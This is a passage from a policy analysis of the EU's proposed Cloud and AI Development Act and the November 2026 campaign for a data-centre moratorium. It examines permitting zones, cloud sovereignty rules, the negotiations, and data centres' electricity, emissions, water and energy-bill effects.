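The EU also supports computing capacity directly. By October 2025 it had selected 19 AI factories, which are centres built around public supercomputers where companies and researchers can train AI models. It also wants to share the cost of much larger AI gigafactories with member states and private investors, and originally planned for up to five. In June 2026 the European Commission said deployment of both types was ongoing.

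The gigafactories would supply only a small part of the planned expansion, since five of them would add just 1 GW even at 200 MW each. Commercial operators would have to build nearly all the rest, which is why the Act concentrates on permits.

### Acceleration zones and the 12-month limit

The Act is a regulation, so once in force it would apply directly in every member state. Its main instrument for data centres is the acceleration zone, an area where developers get permits faster. Under Article 10, each member state in which "data centre capacity is being deployed" would have to designate at least one zone within six months of the Act's entry into force. But most of the Act would apply only after a year, so the deadline would pass before the obligation took effect. The negotiators will presumably correct this inconsistency.

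The national government decides where a zone goes. It must consider factors including the available grid capacity, the minimum and maximum size of data centres that could be built there, the reuse of waste heat, and a preference for previously developed land. These are not minimum standards, so a government could still choose farmland. The government must also involve regional and local authorities and the grid operators, but the Act gives local councils no veto.

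The authorities then carry out the planning procedures and environmental assessments for each zone as a whole and issue what the Commission calls an aggregated baseline permit, which authorises data centres there in general. A developer needs additional permits only for activities that the baseline permit does not cover. The proposal is unclear about what these are. Article 13 excludes installation-specific permits from the baseline permit, while the explanatory text excludes permits for grid connections. Neighbours will care about the difference because it determines how much is still undecided when a particular project is proposed.

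The authorities must decide on the remaining permits within 12 months of the developer submitting a comprehensive application. An authority that needs more time can therefore delay the start of this period by asking for more documents first. Article 13 does not specify what happens if an authority misses the deadline. If a country's law has a special status for projects of national significance, data centres in the zones must receive the highest such status available.

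A single information point would help the developer throughout the project. It can coordinate building permits, water permits and grid applications. It can also inform the public "with the aim of increasing public acceptance of the data centre project". Residents who want to discuss whether to have a data centre at all would therefore have to do so mainly when the government designates the zone.

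### Strategic projects and environmental conditions

All data centres in acceleration zones would automatically count as strategic projects under a separate EU regulation on speeding up environmental assessments, which the Commission proposed in 2025. This status would give them access to faster environmental impact assessments, which authorities consider before deciding whether to permit a project. EU law does not require these assessments for data centres, but many member states do, so the status would make more difference in some countries than in others.

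Confusingly, the Act also has its own category of "data centre strategic project", for which location in a zone is not a condition. The Commission could award this label to projects that meet at least two of five criteria:

- They support essential public services such as healthcare or research.
- They are highly sustainable or innovative.
- They help to stabilise the electricity grid.
- They use chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
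- They relieve a major shortage of computing capacity and help the local economy.

This label mainly helps projects get funding, since member states may support them within the limits of state aid law and they would have better access to EU funds. Because a project needs to meet only two criteria, a data centre that serves hospitals and uses European chips could qualify without being especially sustainable.

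The environmental conditions in the zones are weak. Article 11 specifies which indicators member states must use if they set sustainability requirements, including measures of energy and water consumption that operators already have to report. It sets no maximum PUE, limit on water use or minimum share of renewable electricity, so the Netherlands could set strict limits in its zone while another country set none. The European Commission reports that 72% of public authorities in the consultation supported clear environmental requirements at EU level, but the proposal provides only common measurements. It also gives priority to energy-efficient technology, without the requirement in the Commission's impact assessment that at least 80% of new installations use it.

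### Which cloud services count as sovereign

The Act is also meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The Commission fears that a foreign government could demand access to European data or order a company to cut off its customers.

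The Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. Providers could assess themselves for level 1, but would need an independent audit for levels 2 to 4, with a review every year. Public bodies would have to use services of at least level 1. Member states would also identify public activities that matter for public order, for example in defence, policing or healthcare, and decide which of the higher levels each one needs. Activities that have to move to another cloud service would have up to 12 months.

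A public body may still buy an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative exists, if a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable offers, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Providers under foreign control can also seek level 3 if the Commission decides that their home country meets certain conditions, including that it has no measures to force them to disrupt their services. Private companies can choose whether to assess their own risks, though the Commission could later require it in critical sectors.

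The sovereignty rules cover what public bodies buy and do not restrict who may build in an acceleration zone. Microsoft or Amazon could use a zone on the same terms as a European company, or rent a whole data centre there from a colocation operator. This would probably happen often, since the Commission expects large providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028. The Act could therefore triple capacity in Europe without greatly changing who controls it. In its impact assessment, the Commission wanted European providers to reach 30% of the market by 2035, but the proposal only says that their share should increase.

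### A 200 MW project with and without a zone

Under the ordinary procedure, a developer that wants to build a 200 MW data centre on the edge of Frankfurt first has to find land where the local plan allows one. Many plans do not mention data centres, so the municipality may have to change the plan, which involves a consultation and a council vote. The developer then applies for a building permit and for permission to use water and discharge wastewater. Backup generators for a site of this size also need a permit under EU rules on industrial emissions. National law may require an environmental impact assessment. Residents can object and go to court, as they did in Athenry, Ireland, where Apple gave up a planned data centre in 2018 after years of appeals.

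The developer also needs electricity. A new grid connection takes seven to ten years in established hubs such as Frankfurt and three to five in newer markets such as Spain and Italy, according to the European Commission.

In an acceleration zone, the authorities would have settled the planning questions and assessed the area's environment before the developer arrived. The developer would check that 200 MW is within the zone's size limits, contact the single information point and apply for the permits not covered by the baseline permit. It would receive a decision on these within 12 months of a complete application. If the project still needed its own environmental assessment, the faster procedure would apply.

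A data centre in the zone would not necessarily open any sooner. If ordinary permits take three years, the grid connection takes seven, and the developer applies for both at once, cutting the permits to one year would save no time because the data centre would still have to wait for power. The Act sets no deadline for grid connections. Member states would have to analyse their zones' energy needs where appropriate and make sure grid operators take the results into account, which should help later projects more than the first ones.

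The gain would be much larger on a former industrial site that already has a strong grid connection, where permits may be the main delay. But the Commission notes that such connections may be too small for large projects. It also reports that developers facing long waits increasingly consider generating their own electricity, sometimes with gas turbines. That option could become more attractive if developers get permits quickly but still have to wait for a grid connection.

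### Whether a moratorium could coexist with the Act

The Act was still a proposal when the coalition made its demand, so it did not limit what councils or governments could do in November 2026. Once it applied, it would take precedence over conflicting national law. The proposal does not mention moratoria, so whether the Act would override one depends on how far the pause interferes with the duties the Act creates.

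A complete national moratorium would be hard to defend. A government could argue that it does not need a zone because no capacity "is being deployed" on its territory during the pause. On a literal reading, that works if construction has really stopped, but projects that already have permits would usually continue, and building them is deployment. Article 7 also requires every member state to have a national strategy with measures to support data centre capacity, whether or not anyone is currently building. The EU's Court of Justice interprets laws in light of their purpose, so it would probably not let a government avoid its obligations by banning what the law is meant to speed up.

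A moratorium that leaves out the acceleration zones has a much better chance of complying with the Act. The Act requires only one zone per country and does not oblige anyone to approve data centres outside it, so a government could designate one area with spare grid capacity and pause large projects everywhere else. The Dutch hyperscale rules of 2022, which exempt two areas in the north, follow the same pattern. The government may also consider a maximum size for facilities in the zone. If it chose a tiny or unsuitable zone to get around the Act, the Commission could take it to court.

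A council could still impose a moratorium on data centre development outside a zone, as far as national law allows, but it could not refuse to process applications inside one for a year or two. The baseline permit would already authorise data centres in the area, and the 12-month limit would apply. The council's best opportunity to object would come earlier, when the government consults local authorities about the zone.

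A halt to grid connections, like the one around Dublin, would fit best with the Act, because developers would still get their building permits on time. But it could last only as long as the grid was short of capacity, so it might end before the coalition got the democratic decision it wants.

### How Tech Policy Press presented the conflict

Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication on technology and democracy, published two pieces in November that contrasted the EU's plans with the protests. In the podcast *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash*, released on the first day of action, Jahangir (2026) began by noting that the Commission was celebrating European AI Innovation Month while more than 100 groups prepared to demand a moratorium. Jahangir treated the conflict mainly as one about who decides on Europe's digital future and who pays for it.

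The campaigners gave different reasons for wanting a pause. Owen Espley, the coalition's coordinator, wanted time for a democratic debate about the effects of large data centres. He counted 103 supporting organisations and 85 planned actions. Aurora Gómez of Tu Nube Seca Mi Río described visiting small Spanish towns for four years, where people worry about mining and energy projects as well as data centres. The campaign connected them with people in the cities who were already discussing AI. Rosi Leonard of Friends of the Earth Ireland linked data centres to high electricity bills and to a planned terminal for importing US gas.

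Jahangir also interviewed two journalists who investigate the industry, one about labour abuses on construction sites and the other about secrecy over environmental impact. None of the guests was a data centre operator or a Commission official. The podcast is therefore a good source on what campaigners want, but less useful for judging whether Europe needs the capacity.

The opinion piece of 12 November goes further and calls EU policy on data centres deeply out of step with the public mood. Wade (2026), in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom That Could Benefit Big Tech*, agrees with the Commission that Europe depends too much on American technology companies, but objects that faster permits could strengthen those same companies. The Act gives this argument some support, because the zones are open to American companies.

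The claim about the public mood is less well supported. Wade cites an American exit poll in which 56% of respondents called data centres and AI crucial to their vote for Congress, but that is not evidence of what Europeans think. Wade also writes that thousands of people protested in other European cities, but the documented crowds outside Ireland were in the hundreds. The protests show that opposition is organised and widespread, but European polling would be needed to show that most people share it.

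### The negotiations in November 2026

Parliament and the Council must both approve the Act, and either can amend it. On 18 November 2026, European Parliament Research still listed it as legislation in progress.

Ireland has held the Council's rotating presidency since July and is responsible for drafting the governments' common position until the end of the year, when Lithuania takes over. Wade reports that the Irish draft would make it easier for large American companies to qualify as sovereign providers, as industry lobbyists had asked. This is a critic's reading of the draft, which other governments can still change. Weaker sovereignty criteria would affect the cloud rules but would not in themselves alter the zones or the 12-month limit. When Ireland's presidency began, more than 70 academics called on the country to withdraw from negotiations on certain digital laws because they doubted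 its impartiality.

The Parliament normally sends proposed laws on industry and digital infrastructure to its Committee on Industry, Research and Energy. The committee had already requested a study of Europe's dependence on foreign software, which found that American companies dominate almost every major layer, including the cloud. Other committees can give opinions, and environmental conditions for the zones would be an obvious subject for amendments.

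Data centre operators mostly like the proposal. Their European association, EUDCA, welcomed the zones, the single information points and the strategic projects, and asked for more clarity about how long each stage of permitting would take. The European Commission says European cloud providers support the audits and joint public purchasing. Some find the Act too modest. *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* reports that the German software company Nextcloud wants the sovereignty rules to cover the private sector as well. Non-EU companies consider the proposal discriminatory and worry about losing access to the market. The Commission's summary of who supports which option does not mention environmental groups or residents, although the Commission met civil society organisations during its preparations.

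It is unclear whether any member state or political group in the Parliament has proposed a pause in these negotiations. Governments discuss drafts in closed Council working parties, so a government could have raised the idea without the public knowing.

A single government that wanted a pause could not block the Act. The Commission based it on the EU's powers over the internal market and industrial policy, so the Council can adopt it by qualified majority. Blocking it would normally take at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population.

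## Electricity, emissions and water

The argument for a moratorium starts from the premise that large data centres do a great deal of environmental harm. On its website, Stop Dirty Data Centres blames them for growing fossil fuel use and a "huge thirst for fresh water" that peaks in the hottest weather. The evidence is fairly good on electricity use but weaker on emissions, because estimates depend on assumptions about power plants elsewhere, and on water, because many operators do not report how much they use.

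### Data centres' share of electricity

Data centres use around 3% of the EU's electricity, according to *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026) by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs shared IT systems for borders and policing. The EU consumes about 2,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, so 3% is about 78 TWh.

The industry association EUDCA gives a lower estimate of 57.9 TWh for 2024, or 2.1% of the EU's electricity, in *EED Aligned Data Centre Footprint EU-27 countries, 2024*. It used the definitions in the EU's reporting rules, which only cover data centres of 500 kilowatts or more, so it probably missed many small sites. Its total is also hard to reconcile with an estimate by the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, that data centres in Germany alone used 26 TWh in 2025, about 5% of the country's electricity. If both numbers were right, Germany and Ireland would account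 for more than half of the EU's total, which is unlikely given how many data centres France and the Netherlands have.

Ireland has the highest share in Europe, as Bonserio and Daly (2026), in *Potential impact of the Large Energy User Connection Policy*, point out. The country's Central Statistics Office (CSO) has published metered consumption for every year since 2015:

| Year | Data centres (GWh) | All other customers (GWh) | Data centres' share |
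|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 24,025 | 11% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

Data centres caused 77% of the growth in Irish electricity consumption over those ten years. They now use more than all the country's urban households, which account for 18%. The numbers have some margin of error because meter records do not label data centres, so the statisticians have to identify them, partly by searching for operators' names.

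EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, expected data centres to use 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of national demand, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). The same forecast put consumption in 2025 at 9.4 TWh, almost a quarter more than the meters recorded. EirGrid may define data centres more broadly or have expected faster growth. The Irish Examiner's *Data centre power surge equivalent to adding 160,000 homes to grid* reports that EirGrid forecast a share of 30% as early as 2030. That is plausible given the metered figures, because the share would be just over 30% in 2030 if data centres' consumption kept growing by 10% a year and everyone else's by 2%, as in 2025.

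This growth strains an electricity system with little spare capacity. EirGrid has warned since 2016 that the gap between what Irish power plants can supply and what customers need is narrowing (EirGrid, 2026).

### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

The EU's target concerns capacity, while the environmental effects depend on consumption. The two are related as follows:

Annual use = IT load × average load factor × PUE × 8,760 hours

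The load factor is the average power the servers draw, as a share of the IT load the data centre was built for. The calculation starts from BloombergNEF's estimate of 9 GW of IT load, which tripling would raise to 27 GW. The average PUE in the EU is 1.36, according to a factsheet by eu-LISA. At full load, 9 GW would use 9 × 1.36 × 8,760 ≈ 107,000 GWh, or 107 TWh, a year.

Actual consumption is lower. The EU appears to have no official load factor, but the totals above imply 54% (EUDCA's 58 TWh out of 107 TWh) or 73% (eu-LISA's 78 TWh). The following table applies both to the tripled capacity. It shows today's use as a share of 2,600 TWh and future use as a share of 2,900 TWh. *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), forecasts that EU consumption will reach 2,900 TWh in 2030.

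| Average load factor | 9 GW | 27 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 58 TWh (2%) | 174 TWh (6%) |
| 73% | 78 TWh (3%) | 234 TWh (8%) |
| 100% | 107 TWh (4%) | 322 TWh (11%) |

Tripling capacity would thus add between 116 and 156 TWh a year, three and a half to almost five times Ireland's electricity consumption. Starting from the Commission's 12.4 GW instead would hardly change this result, because today's consumption is the same whichever capacity estimate is right, and tripling capacity triples consumption unless load factors or PUE change.

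Max Schulze claims that German data centres use only 35% of their capacity. Applied to the whole EU, that rate would give electricity use of 38 TWh, well below either published total. Idle servers still draw a good deal of power, so a data centre's electrical load factor can be much higher than the share of its computing capacity in use.

Forecasts for 2030 differ widely, mainly because forecasters disagree about how much developers will build. The IEA expects EU electricity demand to rise by about 300 TWh between 2025 and 2030, with more than 100 TWh of this coming from transport and around 50 TWh from industry. Nearly all the rest comes from buildings, which include data centres, but the IEA expects air conditioning, heat pumps and other commercial uses to cause most of that increase. This leaves less than about 75 TWh for data centres, so the IEA evidently does not expect the EU to triple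 its data-centre capacity by 2030. In the United States, data centres account for about half the forecast growth in electricity demand.

Grundfos, a pump manufacturer that sells cooling equipment, forecasts much higher demand. In its report, it expects the EU's IT load to be 35 GW in 2030 and data centres' share of electricity to be 7% to 9%, according to Slashdot's *Europe Told To Cool Its Datacenter Boom Before Water, Power Run Short* (2026).

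The journalists' network Investigate Europe published the highest figure on 3 December 2026, four weeks after the protests. *Europe’s data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports a year-long investigation into about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries. It found that electricity use could grow tenfold if developers built most of the roughly 800 planned sites, though Schmidt and Joyner consider it unlikely that all of them will go ahead. Lists of planned sites reflect developers' hopes more than future consumption, and the same caution applies to Britain, where 140 proposed schemes could together require 50 GW. According to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, that is 5 GW above the country's current peak demand.

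### Efficiency gains and growing demand

The industry usually replies that data centres are becoming more efficient. In a survey by EUDCA (2026), most operators said they were confident of meeting the targets of the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a voluntary industry agreement on efficiency, renewable energy and water.

However, better cooling can save at most 26% of data centres' electricity, the share that goes to overheads at the average PUE of 1.36. A PUE of 1.2 across all the additional 18 GW would save 14 to 18 TWh a year, about an eighth of the electricity the new data centres would otherwise use.

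The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume today. But generating a video, or having an AI agent carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

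So far, demand has outgrown the savings. Data centres' electricity use worldwide rose 17% in 2025, and AI-focused data centres' use rose 50%. The IEA expects the total to roughly double, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Google, which now uses more electricity than Ireland, increased its consumption from 31 to 43 TWh in a single year, according to the company report cited in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026).

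DIGITALEUROPE, which lobbies for the digital industry in Brussels, opposes minimum efficiency standards for now. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) argues that regulators first need several rounds of reliable data, and that rules on energy, water and waste heat can work against each other. Its argument about the data is reasonable, but the operators have to supply them.

### When new demand raises emissions

A data centre raises emissions if power plants burn more fuel because of it. Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so it does not rise to meet a data centre's demand. The extra electricity comes from the cheapest plant with spare capacity, known as the marginal plant, which in much of Europe is often a gas plant.

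An efficient gas plant emits roughly 350 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilowatt-hour. A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year, so supplying it entirely from gas would emit about 300,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. In hours when wind farms would otherwise have to shut down for lack of customers, the site's demand causes almost no emissions.

Over several years, new demand also changes what investors build. The IEA expects renewables to supply just over 50% of EU electricity in 2026 and 63% in 2030, according to a summary by the energy association AEA. With total consumption rising from about 2,600 to 2,900 TWh, renewable generation would grow by roughly 530 TWh. The additional data centres would need the equivalent of 22% to 30% of that growth. Emissions need not rise if developers build more wind and solar farms in response. But if permits or grid connections limit construction,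 data centres will use clean power that could have replaced coal, gas or petrol elsewhere.

Researchers often avoid this question by using a country's average electricity mix. Greenpeace's *Rechenzentren in den USA ein Drittel klimaschädlicher als in Europa* (June 2026) presented an Öko-Institut study of about 6,700 data centres worldwide. American sites caused 414 grams of CO2 emissions per kilowatt-hour, around a third more than European ones, which implies about 310 grams in Europe. At the European rate, tripling EU capacity would add 36 to 48 million tonnes a year. That is a little over 1% of the EU's total emissions of around 3 billion tonnes, and the added emissions should fall as the electricity mix becomes cleaner.

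Schmidt and Joyner's estimate is much higher. They put current emissions from data centres in the 32 countries at 17 million tonnes a year and calculate that the planned sites could add 116 million, as much as Belgium emits. This assumes that developers build them and run them at full capacity. The total, about 130 million tonnes, would be more than a third of what the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

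Data centres with gas generators on site produce emissions directly. In the United States, satellite images show that land clearing or construction has begun for about a fifth of the projects that plan their own gas plants. The IEA thinks that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation could supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It also notes that operators have to install 30% to 70% extra generating capacity to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load, and that gas turbines are scarce.

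The coalition's claim that fossil fuels increasingly power AI data centres describes the United States better than the EU, where the share of renewables is rising. Ireland could become an exception, because its 2025 grid connection policy lets large data centres run their own gas generators.

### What renewable contracts achieve

Operators say they already run mostly on renewable energy. The share was 87% in the EU's reporting scheme, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, and EUDCA puts it at 90% for colocation. Both figures are based on the energy operators buy. The Öko-Institut instead based its calculation on the electricity the local grid delivers, and attributes emissions of around 310 grams per kilowatt-hour to the same kinds of data centre.

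The cheapest way for an operator to buy renewable electricity is through a guarantee of origin, a certificate that a renewable plant somewhere in Europe has produced a given amount of electricity. If the certificate comes from a Norwegian dam built decades ago, buying it does very little to increase renewable generation. A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract with a particular wind or solar farm. It can add renewable generation if the developer needed the contract to get a loan and build the farm.

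A solar farm that produces 876 GWh a year matches the 100 MW data centre's annual consumption, but it produces nothing at night, when the servers run on whatever power the grid can supply. The Öko-Institut therefore wants data centres to match their consumption with renewable generation at least hour by hour, which it argues would prevent additional emissions. Hourly matching does so only if the wind and solar farms are new, because otherwise the data centre takes clean power from other customers.

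### The EU emissions cap

The EU limits total emissions from power stations and heavy industry through its Emissions Trading System. Each year, companies in the system must hand in one allowance for every tonne of CO2 they emit. The EU caps the number of allowances it issues and lowers the cap annually. Companies can trade allowances with each other.

The cap on emissions complicates the climate argument against data centres. If a new data centre causes a gas plant to emit another 300,000 tonnes, the plant's owner must buy 300,000 more allowances. That leaves fewer for other companies and raises the price, so a steelworks or another power station cuts its emissions by the same amount. As long as the cap holds, the data centre makes the climate target more expensive to meet but does not increase total emissions. A moratorium would not reduce them either, because other companies could use the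 allowances it freed up.

Data centres can still raise emissions despite the cap. When there is a large surplus of allowances, the EU withdraws some and later cancels part of them. Extra demand shrinks the surplus, so the EU cancels fewer allowances and total emissions rise somewhat. The cap covers combustion sites only above 20 MW of fuel input, so it excludes small generators. It also doesn't apply to chip factories in Asia. Governments may loosen the cap if allowances become too expensive, and growing demand from data centres makes that more likely.

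Ireland also has legally binding carbon budgets, which count emissions on its own territory. Paul Deane, an energy researcher at University College Cork, told the Irish Examiner that the growth of Irish data centres in 2025 alone would cause the same emissions as 30,000 additional cars. The European cap may offset those emissions through cuts in other countries, but the Irish government would still have to find savings at home.

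Technology companies also reply that AI will help cut emissions in other sectors. Joshi (2026) checked the most prominent of these claims in *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report published by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, and found that only 26% cited published academic research, while 36% cited no evidence at all. Most of the claims concerned older, specialised forms of AI rather than the chatbots and image generators behind much of the new construction. The IEA is more optimistic and estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035. But these savings would depend on removing barriers to adoption, and much of them could come from industrial software that needs few new data centres.

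### How cooling uses water

Evaporative cooling systems spray water into warm air or over pipes, and the water absorbs heat as it evaporates. This takes up to 1.6 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of heat, as Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Bau von Riesen-Rechenzentren könnte Wasserverbrauch mehr als verdoppeln*. The vapour drifts away, so the local supply loses the water.

In a closed-loop system, the same water circulates through sealed pipes, and fans or chillers release the heat into the air. Once filled, the system needs almost no water, but it uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially on hot days. The term can mislead because many AI servers use a closed loop to carry heat away from the chips, but the operator may still release that heat through an evaporative cooling tower outside. If a developer promises closed-loop cooling, residents therefore have reason to ask how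 the heat leaves the building.

Cooling by evaporating water lowers a data centre's PUE, so a low PUE means little without a figure for water use. Only thirteen of the world's twenty largest operators publish averages for both, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*. Some of them count all the water they take in, while others count only the water they do not return.

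Data centres also use water indirectly, since many power stations need it for cooling. In *Europe Water for Data Centers*, the market researcher Bluefield Research estimates this indirect use at 502 billion litres for Europe in 2026. That is more than 20 times the direct use, which is 19 to 25 billion litres if the EU average of 0.32 litres per kilowatt-hour is applied to the 58 to 78 TWh that data centres consume. Most large technology companies leave indirect use out of their reports, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI infrastructure consumes far more water* (2026). But indirect use is a poor guide to whether a data centre will cause local water shortages, because the water may come from a river hundreds of kilometres away, and the quantity falls as wind and solar power, which need hardly any, replace coal, gas and nuclear plants.

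### The Greenpeace study

On 6 November 2026, the first day of the protests, Greenpeace published an estimate, commissioned from the Öko-Institut, of how much water German data centres use. The data centres used about 13 billion litres for cooling in 2025 and could need up to 27 billion a year by 2030, according to Greenpeace's *Rechenzentren in Deutschland verbrauchen so viel Wasser wie eine Großstadt* (2026). Most of the increase would come from the nearly 30 planned data centres with an IT load above 100 MW. Each would use 200 to 930 million litres a year, depending on its cooling technology.

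The upper figure is technically plausible. A 100 MW site that ran at full load and used only evaporative cooling would need 1.4 billion litres of water a year, but real sites run below full load and can use outside air for cooling in winter. Only about a third of German operators use evaporative cooling in summer.

The Öko-Institut had to estimate consumption because the official data are poor. Around 1,200 German data centres must report their consumption to a national register, but only 482 supplied figures for 2025. The Öko-Institut discarded reports with impossibly high water use, or with more electricity than the site's connection could deliver. That left 139 usable records, fewer than one in eight of the data centres required to report. If sites with good records also manage their water better, the estimate for the rest will be too low.

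A different calculation by the Öko-Institut gives a higher figure of 17 billion litres. It multiplies the 26 TWh that German data centres consume by 0.65 litres per kilowatt-hour, an average from EU reporting. Combined with the EU average of 0.32 litres per kilowatt-hour, this would mean that Germany alone accounts for most of the direct water use of all EU data centres. That is hard to believe for a fairly cool country, and suggests that at least one of the averages is wrong.

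Greenpeace compares the 13 billion litres to the drinking water needs of a city of 275,000 people. That is a small share of the national total, around 0.3% of what Germany's roughly 84 million inhabitants use, and the forecast for 2030 would be 0.7%.

EUDCA makes the same point about Europe, saying that data centres use a very small percentage of all water, and adds comparisons with jeans and American golf courses. Its figure of 416 million litres a year for a midsize data centre of 1 to 5 MW is clearly too high, which hurts the industry's own case. Even a 5 MW data centre running at full load all year would have to use 9.5 litres per kilowatt-hour to reach that figure, about six times what evaporative cooling needs.

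### Dry regions and local supplies

National percentages don't show how data centres affect local water supplies. Greenpeace equates 930 million litres with the annual needs of almost 20,000 people. That much extra demand would be minor for a large city but could double a small town's water use. Evaporative cooling systems also need the most water on the hottest days, when rivers are low and farmers and households need more too. *EU data centre growth must not put local drinking water supplies* (2026), a statement by EurEau, the association of Europe's water suppliers, stresses that the effects are highly local, vary with the season, and can differ from developers' projections.

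This conflict is most obvious in Spain. According to Meta's plans, its data centre in Talavera de la Reina, in central Spain, would use about 665 million litres of water a year, enough for 14,000 of the city's roughly 83,000 people. In late 2024, Amazon asked for permission to use 48% more water at its three existing data centres in Aragón, a drought-prone region in the north-east, citing rising temperatures. Schmidt and Joyner count hundreds of planned data centres in water-stressed parts of Europe.

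Farming uses far more water than data centres in these regions. In a drought, authorities can order farmers to irrigate less, though this reduces the harvest, but a data centre with evaporative cooling has to keep its servers cool or switch them off. Developers could avoid this problem by installing closed cooling systems and paying higher electricity bills. Greenpeace asks for such systems in dry regions and does not demand a general halt to construction in its statement on the study.

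It is hard to check how widespread the problem is. Of 186 large data centres in the Netherlands, 44 had published their electricity use by late 2025 and 47 their water use, according to a Lighthouse Reports investigation summarised in The News International's *Are Europe's data centres hiding their water use?* (2026). In England, the industry body techUK found that 51% of the sites it surveyed used waterless cooling. Tailpipe objects in *Nobody knows how much water UK data centres use* that the survey covered only 73 of roughly 500 commercial data centres and that participation was voluntary. The head of the European Environment Agency has called on the EU to make companies disclose their data centres' energy and water use, according to Weise's *Don’t let Big Tech hide ecological cost of AI* (2026).

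### Where the environmental costs are large

The premise is strongest in Ireland, where data centres have caused most of the growth in electricity demand on a grid that already had little spare capacity. Across the EU, data centres use a moderate share of electricity, 2% to 3%. Tripling capacity would raise that to 6% to 8%, a large share that governments would have to plan power plants and grids around.

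The climate case for a moratorium is weaker than campaigners suggest for data centres that draw power from the European grid, because the emissions cap offsets much of the effect. It is stronger where operators burn gas on site, and where a country has to meet its own climate targets. The campaigners' concern about water is justified for evaporative cooling in dry places, but largely unjustified for closed systems.

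A Europe-wide pause based on size alone would poorly target these environmental harms. A 100 MW data centre with closed cooling, in a region with surplus wind power, may do less harm than a 20 MW site that evaporates drinking water in Aragón. Authorities can tell such projects apart only if operators report what they use, and most operators in Germany do not.

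## Energy bills, housing, jobs and neighbours

The second premise of the case for a moratorium is that large data centres do serious social harm. Stop Dirty Data Centres' claims about housing and jobs have solid evidence behind them, although campaigners overstate some of it. Whether data centres raise energy bills depends largely on how governments and regulators divide the costs.

### Electricity bills

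A household's electricity bill covers the wholesale price of power, the cost of the grid, and taxes. In European wholesale markets, the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour sets the price for everyone buying on the market. If a data centre's demand brings a costlier gas plant into use, other customers pay more too. Suppose customers buy 30,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour and the extra demand raises the price by €1 per MWh. Together they pay €30,000 more, of which a 100 MW data centre pays €100.

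New power plants can bring the price back down, but they take longer to build than data centres. Arka Chanda, who studies the energy transition at the London School of Economics, told British MPs in July 2026 that a data centre takes one to two years to build and new generation about three. Chanda therefore expected some upward pressure on prices in the short term, according to the transcript in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026).

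Grid charges can fall instead, because most grid costs are fixed and a new customer helps to pay them. If a grid costs €1 billion a year and delivers 10 TWh, customers pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Adding 1 TWh of data centre demand lowers that average to about 9.5 cents if the new lines it requires cost €50 million a year, but raises it to about 10.5 cents if they cost €150 million a year. Large users usually pay less than the average rate, so in practice other customers' charges start to rise at a lower line cost than this example suggests.

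Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, told the same hearing that data centres could lower British bills, because the country has built more grid while demand has fallen. This would work best if data centres used batteries or their own generators when the grid is under strain. Langengen also confirmed that developers pay for only part of the necessary grid upgrades and that the rest is added to everyone's bills. Chanda warned that forecasts of data centres' global energy demand differ by a factor of seven, and that households may have to pay for unused lines if grid operators build for customers who never arrive.

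One MP at the hearing cited price rises of up to 260% near American data centres over five years. Britain is unlikely to see similar local rises because, like most EU countries, it has a single national wholesale price, which would spread any increase over the whole country.

Any effect of data centres on household bills should be easiest to find in Ireland. Irish households pay some of the highest electricity prices in the EU, but this alone does not show that data centres raise bills, because Ireland also depends heavily on gas and has a small grid serving a sparse population.

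The coalition also says that governments give data centre developers discounts on energy. Danny Mekic, a Dutch technology expert, said in EenVandaag's *Protest tegen 'stroomslurpend' Microsoft-datacenter, maar kunnen we zonder?* (2026) that households pay dozens of times more for electricity than data centres do. That is about right for the Dutch energy tax, which falls from around 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for households to well under half a cent for the largest users, including factories. It cannot be true of the whole price, because wholesale power alone costs roughly a third of what a Dutch household pays.

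Sweden introduced a much lower electricity tax for data centres in 2017 and ended it in 2023. In Ireland, households paid about €50 million a year in extra network charges from 2010 so that large energy users, including data centres, could pay less. Ireland ended that discount in 2022. Neither country had to stop data centre construction to end its discount.

### How a grid queue delays homes

The grid operator has to keep a customer's contracted capacity free even if the customer has not finished building. Suppose a substation has 120 MW to spare and a data centre reserves 100 MW. A housing developer who applies for 25 MW a month later has to wait for a new transformer or power line, even though the data centre may not open for years.

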